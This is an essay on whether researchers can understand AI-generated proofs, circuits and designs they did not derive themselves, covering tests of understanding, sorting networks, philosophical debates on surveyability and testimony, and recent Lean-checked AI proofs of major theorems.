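# Can researchers understand AI-proposed designs they did not derive themselves?

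## What counts as understanding a design, and what counts as accepting it

AI systems now produce proofs, drug molecules, circuits, game strategies and training methods that no person worked out. People can use such a result because it passed a check, or they can come to see why it works. Long multiplication shows the difference. Someone who types 27 × 34 into a calculator and gets 918 has good reason to rely on the answer. Someone who knows the rule for long multiplication can also explain that 918 is 810 plus 108, because 34 is 30 + 4, and that the second row of the written sum shifts one place to the left because it counts tens. If a pupil forgets the shift and gets 189, the calculator shows only that the answer is wrong, but someone who knows the rule can see that the pupil added 108 and 81, in effect multiplying 27 by 7.

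The education researcher Liping Ma asked schoolteachers about this mistake. All of them recognised it as a problem of learning, not carelessness, but they disagreed about how to correct it. According to *Mathematical Understanding*, by the logician Jeremy Avigad (2026), Ma concluded that the Chinese teachers in the study had a deeper and more flexible grasp of elementary mathematics than the American ones. The comparison between countries is shaky because the study included 72 Chinese and 23 American teachers, and the Americans were not a random sample (American Scientist 2000). Still, people who can all spot a wrong answer differ in what else they can do about it.

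### Designs, searches and checks

A *design* here is any result offered for use or belief, such as a proof, a molecule, a circuit, a strategy or a training method. *Search* means generating many candidates and keeping those that score best on a stated measure. A *learned system* is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data or playing against itself, rather than from rules a person wrote. Search and learned systems overlap, since training is itself a kind of search through a program's numerical settings.

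Search tends to find designs that work without showing why they work. The program generates a candidate, scores it, keeps or drops it, and alters the survivors to make new candidates. None of these steps requires an explanation, and if a tidy design and a tangled one score the same, nothing favours the tidy one. Someone who works forward from an idea still has that idea at the end, whereas a search leaves only the winning design and the scores. *Varieties of mathematical understanding* (Avigad, 2023) gives an example from geometry. Researchers wanted to pack regular tetrahedra (pyramids with four equal triangular faces) as densely as possible, and a mixture of insight, simulation and computer search led to a packing that fills 4000/4671 of space, about 86%. Nobody doubts the packing, but Avigad remarks that nothing seems special about that fraction and that no larger theory surrounds it.

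*Verification* is a check that a design meets its stated requirement. *Acceptance* is relying on a design because it passed a check or came from a trusted source. A design can pass a check without anyone knowing why it works, and mathematicians noticed the same about proofs long before computers. *Understanding in Mathematics* (Hamami and Morris, 2023) quotes Henri Poincaré's 1908 observation that most readers of a proof want to know why the steps come in this order and not another, as well as whether each step is correct.

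Even pure acceptance takes some understanding, though, because somebody has to know what the requirement means. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) argues this with a regress. Suppose a mathematician wants a machine to confirm that a formal statement S captures an informal question Q. The machine can compare only formal statements, so someone must first write Q formally, as S′. The same question then arises about whether S′ captures Q, so eventually a person has to judge, unaided, that a formal statement means what the question meant. The argument seems right and applies well beyond mathematics. For example, a program can confirm that a circuit meets its specification even if the engineer specified the wrong thing.

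### Four tests of understanding

Much recent philosophy describes understanding by what it lets a person do. This suggests testing whether the person can explain why the design works, predict what a change will do, build a working variant, and use the idea on a new problem.

Explaining has to mean more than repeating a sentence. The philosopher Alison Hills, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) summarises, gives the example of a person who believes on someone's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, but has only a dim sense of how the second claim supports the first. This person lacks what Hills calls "cognitive control", the ability to work with the link between the two claims and draw further inferences from it. The example is relevant to AI-made designs because a language model will supply an explanation along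 with the design, and a reader can accept both on trust.

The prediction criterion comes from Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, set out de Regt and Dieks's account in two steps. Scientists can understand a phenomenon if there is an intelligible theory of it. A theory is intelligible to scientists, in a given context, if they can recognise its characteristic qualitative consequences without exact calculation. Avoiding exact calculation is the demanding requirement, because anybody can learn what a change does to a design by making the change and running the check again. To meet it, a person must be able to say beforehand, at least roughly, what effect the change will have.

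Building a variant requires a more active kind of understanding. According to Avigad, understanding a proof involves being able to justify each inference and to discover the proof "and others like it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a car mechanic who can make sense of an engine they have never seen before and anticipate how changing one part will affect the rest.

Unlike making a variant, reuse means applying a design's idea to a different problem. Krenn and colleagues imagine that someone discovers the best material yet for storing energy, which could transform batteries. They would count the discovery as understanding only if chemists could apply the underlying principles elsewhere without a computer.

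Some philosophers doubt that abilities set understanding apart from ordinary knowledge. Emily Sullivan points out that even knowing a traffic light is red takes an ability, since the driver must be someone who would have got the colour right had it been different. Kareem Khalifa calls the abilities involved in understanding "especially unspecial". Even if both are right, the tests can still be used, because they measure what a person can do, whatever mental state lies behind it. Stephen Grimm's view is a bigger problem for the test that requires an explanation, because he allows that someone may understand a thing without being able to put it into words. A mechanic who could repair and adapt any engine but not say how would pass three tests and fail one. Recording that result seems more useful than arguing over whether the mechanic really understands.

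A feeling of insight does not count toward passing any of the tests. De Regt argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and people often misjudge how well they understand something. The tests also do not require that the person could have derived the design, though philosophers dispute whether understanding requires that ability.

### The tests on a sorting network

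A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons that puts numbers in order. The numbers enter on parallel lines. Each comparator joins two lines and swaps their numbers if they are in the wrong order. Because the list is the same for every input, hardware can make many of the comparisons at once, which is why graphics processors use sorting networks. According to *Enhanced Optimization with Composite Objectives and Novelty Pulsation* (2019), many recent advances in the design of these networks came from evolutionary search, in which a program repeatedly alters and selects candidates.

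A network is easy to check because if it sorts every string of zeros and ones, it sorts everything. Checking a network with eight lines therefore takes only 256 trials, rather than the 40,320 needed to try every ordering of eight different numbers. Suppose a network wrongly leaves a larger number *a* ahead of a smaller number *b*, and we relabel each input as 0 if it is no greater than *b* and as 1 otherwise. A comparator only picks out the smaller and the larger of two values, and the relabelling never reverses an order, so the labels end up where the numbers did, with a 1 ahead of a 0. Any network that fails therefore fails on some string of zeros and ones. This argument explains why the check works for all networks, but not why a particular network passes.

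The smallest network for four lines, numbered 0 to 3, has five comparators. *Asynchronous Evolution of Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2023) lists them as (0,1), (2,3), (0,2), (1,3), (1,2). Let the smaller number always go to the lower-numbered line. A person can then pass all four tests:

1. **Explain.** The network is a little tournament. The first two comparators sort two pairs. Comparator (0,2) matches the two smaller numbers, which sends the smallest of all to line 0, and (1,3) likewise sends the largest to line 3. The last comparator orders the two left in the middle.
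2. **Predict.** Take away that last comparator. The smallest and largest numbers still arrive correctly. The middle two come out reversed exactly when the two smallest numbers started in different pairs, which happens in 16 of the 24 possible orderings.
3. **Vary.** Pair the lines differently at the start, with (0,2), (1,3), then (0,1), (2,3), then (1,2). This also sorts.
4. **Reuse.** The last three comparators of the original merge two sorted pairs. Kenneth Batcher's construction of 1968 applies the same idea at larger sizes: sort each half, then merge. For eight lines it uses 19 comparators, the fewest possible.

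Batcher's method is no longer the best at sixteen lines, where it needs 63 comparators and both people and computers have found networks with 60. *Some comments on the structure of the best known networks sorting 16 elements* (2018) analyses two earlier networks, by Green and van Voorhis, in two phases. The first roughly sorts the elements into the pattern of a four-dimensional cube, and the second tidies the cube's layers. The first phase is much shorter in the 60-comparator networks that computers found later, so this explanation only partly fits them.

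Larger networks are even harder to understand. *Depth-13 Sorting Networks for 28 Channels* (2025) reports networks for 27 and 28 lines with 13 layers, one fewer than the previous best. A layer is a set of comparators that can act at the same time. The search covered only networks that are their own mirror image, and it built up the sixth layer one comparator at a time, keeping a few promising partial networks at each step. These two methods explain why the search succeeded, but not why these particular comparators sort 28 numbers.

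A reader who knew only this much could not explain the network but would do partly well on the test of prediction. By symmetry, removing a comparator must spoil exactly as many strings of zeros and ones as removing its mirror image, though finding out how many would take a computer. The reader could also make one variant easily. A number larger than all the others, fed in on the last line, will stay there, so deleting that line and its comparators leaves a working network for 27 inputs. The reader could reuse the advice to try symmetry, which is a lesson about searching. So the reader understands something about the network, though much less than about the four-line one, and understanding here is a matter of degree.

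In learned systems, prediction and control might separate further from explanation. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Xeno-Interpretability* that researchers could find a pattern of activity inside a language model, manipulate it and predict the resulting behaviour, even if no human concept captures what the pattern represents. Krenn and colleagues were more hopeful. They held that a machine with real understanding should always be able to pass it on to a human expert, and proposed a test of this understanding in which a referee questions teacher and student separately and compares their explanations.

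Neither position has much support yet. Krenn and colleagues present theirs as a belief. Pierucci and colleagues prove that an idealised model has more possible internal distinctions than there are finite descriptions, but they leave open whether trained models use any of the extra distinctions. A real model is also finite, and its numerical settings already describe every distinction it computes, though at impractical length. The remaining worry is that some descriptions may be too long or too strange for people to use.

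### One person's understanding and a community's

A community can understand something that no member understands alone. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard, whom Avigad quotes, listed what someone would need to know to understand the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem completely, including Robert Langlands's techniques for cyclic base change, Barry Mazur's work on the Eisenstein ideal and the theory of moduli spaces of elliptic curves. He knows experts on each of these topics, but doubts that any one person would feel confident answering questions on everything on the list.

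Each of those experts accepts large parts of the proof. This differs from trusting a calculator's display because somebody can explain each part, and the others can ask them. A community understands a design when its members can collectively pass the four tests. This requires a specialist for each piece and somebody who knows how the pieces fit together.

Communities also decide what they will accept as an explanation, and their standards change. Newton thought that nobody had properly understood an algebraic solution to a geometrical problem until someone recast it as geometry, a demand that Avigad treats as long obsolete. Judgments about whether a person can explain a design will therefore become outdated. Tests of prediction, variation and reuse depend less on changing standards, because the altered design either behaves as the person said or does not.

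Accepting a design without understanding it can be reasonable. Engineers rely every day on theorems they could not prove. According to an essay in Boston Review, John Harrison of Intel asked how anyone could trust bridges and aircraft if the mathematics behind them were in doubt, and answered that machines should check the proofs. Doctors prescribe paracetamol while pharmacologists still argue about how it relieves pain. But the engineer can usually find a mathematician who understands the theorem, and the doctor has decades of experience with the drug. A design newly found by a search may have no expert who understands it and no record of use.

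## Philosophical arguments on whether understanding requires derivation

People can understand things they did not derive, since almost everyone who understands Pythagoras's theorem learned it from somebody else. If understanding did require derivation, people could only accept designs produced by a search, because nobody has worked forward to them from an idea. But philosophers have defended the weaker claims that a person must at least be able to survey the derivation, or must redo part of it.

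### Tymoczko on proofs that nobody can survey

The best-known argument dates from 1979, three years after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check the many cases in their proof that four colours suffice for any map. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko held that a proof is convincing, surveyable and formalizable. It persuades a rational person who works through it, mathematicians can check it from beginning to end, and someone could in principle write it out as a chain of purely logical steps. Tymoczko then argued roughly as follows:

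1. A traditional proof gives knowledge that does not depend on experience, because mathematicians can survey it.
2. No mathematician can survey the whole Appel–Haken proof, since part of it exists only as a computer run.
3. Mathematicians believe that part because experience tells them that the machine and the program are reliable.
4. So the four-colour theorem rests partly on an experiment, and anyone who calls it a theorem has changed the meaning of "proof".

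Tymoczko imagined a brilliant Martian mathematician called Simon, who at first publishes ordinary proofs but later just tells colleagues that a proof is too long to write out and that he has checked it. They come to accept "Simon says" as a good enough reason. Tymoczko thought that relying on a computer has the same form, except that we have better evidence that computers are reliable. Simon resembles a modern AI prover more than he resembles the program of 1976, which only worked through cases that Appel and Haken gave it.

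Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying a proof is how people check that it is a proof, not part of what makes it one. Whether a proof can be surveyed also depends on the reader, and teachers do not withdraw a proof because their students cannot follow it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that hand calculation already brings experience into mathematics, because anyone who uses a long sum trusts that whoever did it was careful. According to the mathematician Alexander Gamburd, in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), Haken told a congress in 1978 that a computer run is indeed a physical experiment and therefore cannot be part of a proof. Haken added that people could do the computer's work by hand, but less reliably, and that a single large configuration would take about 3,000 hours.

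Proof assistants have since reduced what people must take on trust. They check every step with a small program called a kernel, which a person can survey even when the proof is far too long. But kernels can have bugs. *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) notes that a bug in the kernel of the proof assistant Coq briefly let it certify incorrect theorems in the early 2010s. Tymoczko's third premise therefore still holds, but it applies equally to a proof accepted on the word of human referees, who can also make mistakes.

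The argument is about what justifies belief in a theorem. Avigad notes that philosophers of mathematics have traditionally asked about justification, although mathematicians also want understanding. The British mathematician Frank Bonsall, quoted in Boston Review, complained that nobody can reach their own understanding of a proof while part of it is "hidden away in a box".

Being able to inspect a proof may not help a reader understand it. Gamburd borrows the mathematician Akshay Venkatesh's example of a machine proof, by William McCune, that a single axiom is enough to define a group, one of the basic structures of algebra. The proof is thirty lines long, and a reader cannot follow any two in a row. A patient person could presumably still check each step, so checking every step is not enough for understanding. It also does not seem strictly necessary. Someone who knows why Appel and Haken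 could reduce every map to a finite list of cases understands much of their proof without having looked at the cases.

### Opaque processes and inspectable products

The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys gave the standard definition of *epistemic opacity* in 2009, writing about computer simulations. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the steps that matter to its result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. A program that nobody has read is opaque but may stop being so once someone reads it, whereas a simulation with more relevant steps than anyone could follow in a lifetime is essentially opaque.

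The definition by itself implies nothing about designs. An argument that people cannot understand AI-made ones needs a further premise, which is not Humphreys's:

1. The search or training that produced the design is opaque, often essentially so.
2. A person who does not know the steps that led to a result cannot understand why the result holds.
3. So nobody can understand the design.

The second premise is false in general. August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, and chemists can understand benzene without knowing about the daydream. Similarly, the explanation of the four-line sorting network as a small tournament would be just as good if a program had found the network by blind trial and error.

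In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023), Eamon Duede draws on an old distinction between discovering a claim and justifying it. Scientists may use an opaque network to decide where to look. If they then establish the claim by their usual methods, they do not have to rely on the network to justify it, so its opacity does no harm.

This reply works only if people can inspect something besides the process, such as a molecule or a short proof. It fails for a weather simulation, which produces a forecast without reasons, so the only support for the forecast is the simulation itself. A trained network is a harder case because the design is itself a process. The mathematician Stepan Nesterov, in *Can AI truly prove anything?* (2026), observes that anybody can now train a network to beat a grandmaster at chess, but nobody can look at its matrices and say what chess insight it uses.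 *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), on AI-guided proofs in a branch of analysis, notes that a system can be "completely visible and yet remain practically opaque". Understanding therefore depends much more on whether people can make sense of the product than on whether they could have watched the search.

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan argues that people can learn about the world from a model without knowing its inner workings, provided they have evidence that the model tracks what actually produces the phenomenon. Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence *link uncertainty*. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation is transparent, since counters on a board simply move if too few of their neighbours are the same colour, and the board soon divides into blocks. But the model explains why real cities are segregated only if real people move for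 that sort of reason. A network that classifies photographs of moles is opaque, but dermatologists have plenty of independent evidence that a mole's appearance is connected with cancer. Sullivan therefore holds that the network can give some understanding, which is limited by missing evidence rather than by the network's complexity.

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied that explaining a phenomenon with a network requires some understanding of the network too. They seem right about explanation. A dermatologist who knew that the network responds to real signs of melanoma, but not which signs, could not say why it flagged one mole and not another.

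But Sullivan has identified a separate requirement that transparency does not meet. Physicists face this requirement with theorems about matter, because even after a proof is checked, someone has to connect its assumptions to the material. *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (2026), which concerns a theorem about disordered quantum systems, warns that formal checking can show that a theorem follows from its formal assumptions without supplying any physical understanding of why the result is true.

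### Whether one person can tell another

If the product makes sense to somebody, or to a machine, the next problem is how anyone else comes to share the understanding. Alison Hills, whose notion of cognitive control came up earlier, holds that hearing the explanation and believing it is not enough:

1. To understand why something is so, a person must be able to work with the reason, which includes putting it in their own words, inferring the result from it, and doing the same in a similar case.
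2. A person who hears the reason and trusts the speaker comes to know the reason but does not thereby gain these abilities, any more than a person learns to swim from a description.
3. So testimony alone cannot pass on understanding, and the learner has to do some of the reasoning.

In a well-known example from Duncan Pritchard, an adult tells a young child that faulty wiring caused a house fire. The child now knows why the house burned down, but has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire.

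Hills's critics think the example is about how little the child knows. Paulina Sliwa argues that understanding why something happened is the same as knowing why, so testimony can supply it as it supplies other knowledge. In *Testifying Understanding* (2017), Kenneth Boyd claims only that testimony is enough in easy cases. An adult who already knows roughly how electrical fires start would understand as soon as they heard about the wiring, and could then answer questions about it.

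Hills could answer that this adult also does the reasoning, but quickly and from existing knowledge. The two sides would then differ mainly over what "testimony alone" means. Both can agree that the hearer contributes something, and that someone who already knows the subject has less new reasoning to do. Gamburd reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster explained the main ideas of an AI-assisted proof about fluid equations to Terence Tao in a half-hour telephone call, from which presumably few other people could have learned as much.

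In a passage Gamburd quotes, Poincaré says that when he repeats a proof he reinvents it, even if he would not have been gifted enough to create it. He is, in a sense, deriving the proof with a guide. Gamburd's essay also quotes the mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin, who compares receiving an AI proof to landing on the summit of Everest by air instead of climbing it. This comparison omits the most common way up, climbing a route that someone else found, which is closer to what Poincaré describes.

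A reader also does not need to rederive the whole argument. The physicists' paper recommends isolating manageable pieces of a long machine-made argument and rederiving them by familiar methods, possibly with the help of AI. If the pieces are well chosen, this may be enough to pass the four tests. But the strategy is meant for a kind of proof that is only beginning to appear, so it has little record yet.

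Krenn and colleagues assumed that a machine with real understanding could pass it on. Federica Malfatti has argued that speakers can also produce understanding in their hearers by passing on a theory they do not understand themselves. A teacher who recites a sound theory without grasping it can still give a bright pupil what the pupil needs to understand it. If Malfatti is right, people could learn from an AI's explanations without first settling whether the AI understands anything.

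### Whether acceptance should wait for understanding

These disputes became practical in November 2026, when the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers, received a proof in the form of 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean. According to McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, no human has read the code through. Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede responded in December. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that this is not what mathematicians want from a proof. Their reasoning comes to this:

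1. A proof gives a mathematician a reason to believe a theorem that does not depend on anyone's word, because in principle the mathematician can check it alone.
2. It has done this by being intelligible and shareable, so that experts can grasp its ideas and pass them on.
3. Nobody can grasp or share the ideas in the Riemann code.
4. So the code does not do what a proof is for.

Duede defends this view, having earlier argued that opacity need not matter. The two positions are consistent because in the earlier cases an opaque network suggested a claim and people justified it in their own way, whereas here people cannot read the justification.

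The first premise gives the argument less support than it appears to. A mathematician can also run Lean's checker alone or, with enough patience, write and run another. This also gives them a reason to accept the result that goes beyond anyone's word, although it relies on hardware and software, as Tymoczko described. But the checker cannot show why primes behave as the hypothesis says they do, so the case has to rest on insight rather than independence from testimony. Ordinary proofs also provide less certainty than the ideal suggests, since De Toffoli and Duede themselves describe them as full of gaps, tacit assumptions and small mistakes.

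On the opposing view, the check settles whether the theorem is true, and understanding can come later. Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean organisations that examined the proof declared "full confidence" in it. András Juhász of Oxford, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), wants mathematics to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whoever or whatever makes the discoveries. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind similarly argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that standards of proof and understanding have always evolved, and that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces, as it did for the largest human proofs. On this view, the third premise above is true only for now. In Humphreys's terms,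 the code is opaque, but nobody has shown that it is essentially opaque.

In an essay finished in September 2026, after OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, Gamburd distinguishes a *demonstration*, which shows a person why a theorem is true, from a *certificate*, which only makes it certain. Gamburd concedes that mathematicians rely every day on theorems they have not checked, but compares this to holding a promissory note, because anyone with the training can ask to see the demonstration. If nobody could read the proof, nobody could redeem the note. Gamburd therefore proposes that nothing should count as mathematics until a person has understood it and can show the next person why it is true.

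"Counting as mathematics" is ambiguous, since a community can believe a theorem, build on it, or give a prize for it. Number theorists have published many results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and it would be strange to keep treating that assumption as doubtful after the check has removed the doubt. Withholding prizes and publication makes more sense, because nobody loses any knowledge and AI companies gain a reason to explain their results. Gamburd thinks they have no such reason at present.

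Yu and Jia propose a milder requirement that, for each reader, every proof have at least one shortened version that the reader has the resources to check and that stays close enough to the original. In their notation, each reader *a* must accept the shortened proof at some cost *c* no greater than the reader's budget β(*a*) and some divergence in meaning *d* no greater than the reader's tolerance δ(*a*). They admit that nobody has a standard measure of *d*. A bigger problem is that their "readers" include machines, and that their sketch replaces omitted parts of a proof with cryptographic hashes, short codes that reveal whether a text has changed. A reader can use a hash to confirm that the missing pages are unchanged, but not to understand them. A proof could therefore meet the requirement while every human reader failed the four tests.

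Doğan challenges all such demands by asking why AI should be able to prove so well and yet be unable to explain. If AI can do both, an explanation would come soon, and the dispute would lose most of its importance.

One answer is that developers have rewarded AI systems for proving. A proof checker works automatically and with few resources, and Gamburd points out that its verdict does not depend on whether anyone can read the proof. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao calls exposition a "fuzzier" target than verification. He thinks current tools often fail to relate a result to earlier work or to give an overview, and that some proofs are written so smoothly that the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. But he expects the tools to improve considerably.

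*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) found that AI tends to reconstruct results from foundations where a person would cite a known theorem, which may be why its proofs are long-winded. Readers who know this can allow for it, so the habit seems more like an unfamiliar convention than a barrier to understanding.

Yu and Jia raise a third possibility, that some AI proofs may have no short explanation. Logicians have shown that some true statements have only long proofs within a given formal system, and Yu and Jia find it plausible that AI provers are producing proofs that resist compression for this reason. That is possible, but the theorems do not show that any result people care about is like this. They also apply only relative to a given system, and moving to a stronger system can shorten some proofs enormously. The first two possibilities seem likelier for now, and both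 suggest that AI's weakness at explaining is temporary.

### What each position predicts

Tymoczko's argument implies that machine-checked results should sometimes fail the way experiments do, through faulty equipment or a badly posed question, and that repeating the check with different software should be worthwhile. Teller, Detlefsen and Luker could accept this, but would add that hand-written proofs fail too, so what matters is which kind fails more often.

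The strong argument from opacity is the easiest to refute, because it is wrong if people can explain even one design from an opaque search well enough to pass the four tests. Duede's view predicts many such explanations, mostly where the AI system produced a hint or an object that people could study by their own methods. It gives less reason to expect them where the design is itself a large trained network.

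AI-found drugs offer a way to decide between Sullivan and the critics. If Sullivan is right, explanations of these drugs should come from laboratory work on what the molecule does in the body, even while the model that picked it remains a black box. Räz and Beisbart's reply suggests that scientists cannot learn why the model picked that molecule until someone finds out what the model was responding to.

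Hills's account predicts that people who have only heard an explanation will repeat it correctly but do badly on a new problem, and that practice will close this gap. Boyd's account predicts little or no gap among experts in easy cases. To test the two accounts fairly, researchers would have to give two groups the same explanation and let only one practise.

If De Toffoli and Duede are right about what proofs are for, mathematicians should cite unread proofs as facts and take few new methods from them. Their opponents' view implies that explanations will arrive eventually, but they have not said how long this should take, so the view is hard to test. Doğan's question suggests a more definite prediction. If AI explains badly only because nobody has trained it to explain, its explanations should improve once developers reward good ones. If developers seriously try this and readers still cannot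 use the ideas on new problems, the case for essential opacity will be much stronger.

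## Case histories of proofs that computers have checked and nobody has read

The four-colour theorem is the oldest famous case, and mathematicians have had fifty years to make sense of its proof. Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of them. They drew up a list of patches, which are small groups of neighbouring countries, and argued that this map would have to contain at least one of them. For each patch, a computer then confirmed that a four-colouring of some smaller map can always be turned into a four-colouring of the whole map. Since four colours are enough for every smaller map, they would be enough for this one too, which contradicts the assumption.

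A person can follow why a patch from the list has to appear. On a globe where exactly three countries meet at every corner, the proof gives each country a score of 6 minus the number of its neighbours. By Euler's formula, the scores add up to 12. The proof then moves points between neighbouring countries by fixed rules. This leaves the total at 12, so some country must end up with a positive score. Appel and Haken designed their rules so that this happens only near a patch on the list.

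In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a new proof of the four-color theorem with 633 patches, fewer than half as many as before, and only 32 rules for passing points. In 2005 Georges Gonthier used the proof assistant Coq to complete a version that covered both the computer's cases and the reasoning that people had done by hand.

The re-proofs made the strategy easier to explain, and the 1997 one also gave a faster method for colouring maps. Graph theorists use the scoring technique on many other problems, so the strategy passes the test of reuse. But neither re-proof explains why all 633 patches pass, beyond the fact that a computer checked each one. Experts have rules of thumb for guessing whether a new patch would pass, but they have to run the program to be sure.

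### What Lean checks and what it leaves to people

A proof in Lean has two parts: a statement, and code that proves it. In November 2026 Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask about Lean code written by AI, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the formal statement match the intended one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the checker?

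Software can answer most of this, but a person has to judge whether the statement is right, as the regress argument showed. Buzzard gives a short piece of Lean code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. But the code allows any natural numbers, and Lean counts 0 as one. The statement is therefore false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody could prove the false statement. A statement that is accidentally easy to prove is more dangerous. If the code had required a, b and c to be less than 0, no natural numbers would qualify, so the statement would be automatically true and Lean would accept a trivial proof of it.

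Some statements are too long to check quickly. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it. This is reasonable here because a wrongly defined group would probably make the theorem false, and so impossible to prove. The argument would be weak for a theorem that a mistaken definition could make easier to prove.

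Buzzard's computer ran out of memory while compiling Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he declined to vouch for the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores.

Lean code does not always check the paper it comes with. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of them with Lean code, according to Buzzard. In about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Even when the code does prove the main theorem, it may not follow the paper's proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can produce infinite speeds. They found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The theorem is still proved, but a reader who gets stuck on a step of the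 paper cannot assume that Lean has checked that step.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. It equals zero at infinitely many points in a strip of the complex plane, and Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that these points all lie on the strip's center line, where the real part is ½. If they do, the number of primes up to any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

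On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI model Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the proof came as 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files, with no comments and only a four-page note to accompany them. The code also proves the corresponding hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which govern the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13.

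Alpöge started from an argument by Sergei Stepanov that settles a similar hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. Stepanov's argument uses functions that are zero several times over at one point, as x³ is at 0. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this. Maier reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating the repeated zeros with a very long chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. In the note, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Alpöge writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He also admits that he has not mastered large parts of the argument.

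The note alone did not persuade one expert, who told Quanta that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization". If other mathematicians shared this view, they accepted the result only because Lean had checked the proof, which is unusual.

The check was strong. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof a day after its release and answered each of Buzzard's questions. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal statement more than a year earlier, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so it is hard to see how anyone could have adjusted it to suit the proof. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two comparison programs confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib.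 Several independently written checkers accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false one. One checker needed less than half an hour, according to Sutherland (2026) in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, while a person reading one line a second without a break would need more than six months.

News reports also gave the proof's length in pages, but those figures are much less reliable than the line count. Alpöge's note mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages. Landymore reports that Alpöge later called that figure a joke, and Alpöge seems to have padded the text on purpose. Landymore gives the real length as 60,000 pages, but nobody else could count them because Alpöge had not released the document.

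### How much of the Riemann proof people can follow

Bartosz Naskręcki built an online atlas of the proof, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). It describes one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that turn the estimate into the theorem. The estimate concerns sums over primes, of which the simplest is

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y.

Here n runs over the whole numbers up to y, Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p and 0 otherwise, and γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, G(y) stays within about 0.046√y of a fixed number. Alpöge and Claude prove a weaker but sufficient result: for arbitrarily large Y, certain combinations of such sums stay below a bound only slightly higher than √y for all y from Y to Y^1.5. The proof of this bound uses the theta lifts.

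The rest is easier to follow. Roughly speaking, a zero with real part β makes the sum swing up and down by y^β. If β were greater than ½, the upward swings would eventually exceed the ceiling, so there are no zeros to the right of the middle line. The zeta function's mirror symmetry would pair any zero on the left with one on the right, so there are none on the left either.

A reader who has followed this much can make predictions without running any code. For example, if the ceiling were y^0.55 instead, the same reasoning could not rule out zeros with real parts between 0.45 and 0.55. But people cannot yet explain why the ceiling holds.

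Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) gives its length as about 76,000 lines in a compact edition and 300,000 in a readable one, so a shorter proof is not always more readable. More than 99% of the original lines were unnecessary, much as Alpöge had expected. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, had already compiled the original and run it through two kernels. On 26 November, six kernels accepted the compact edition in Rubinstein's checks.

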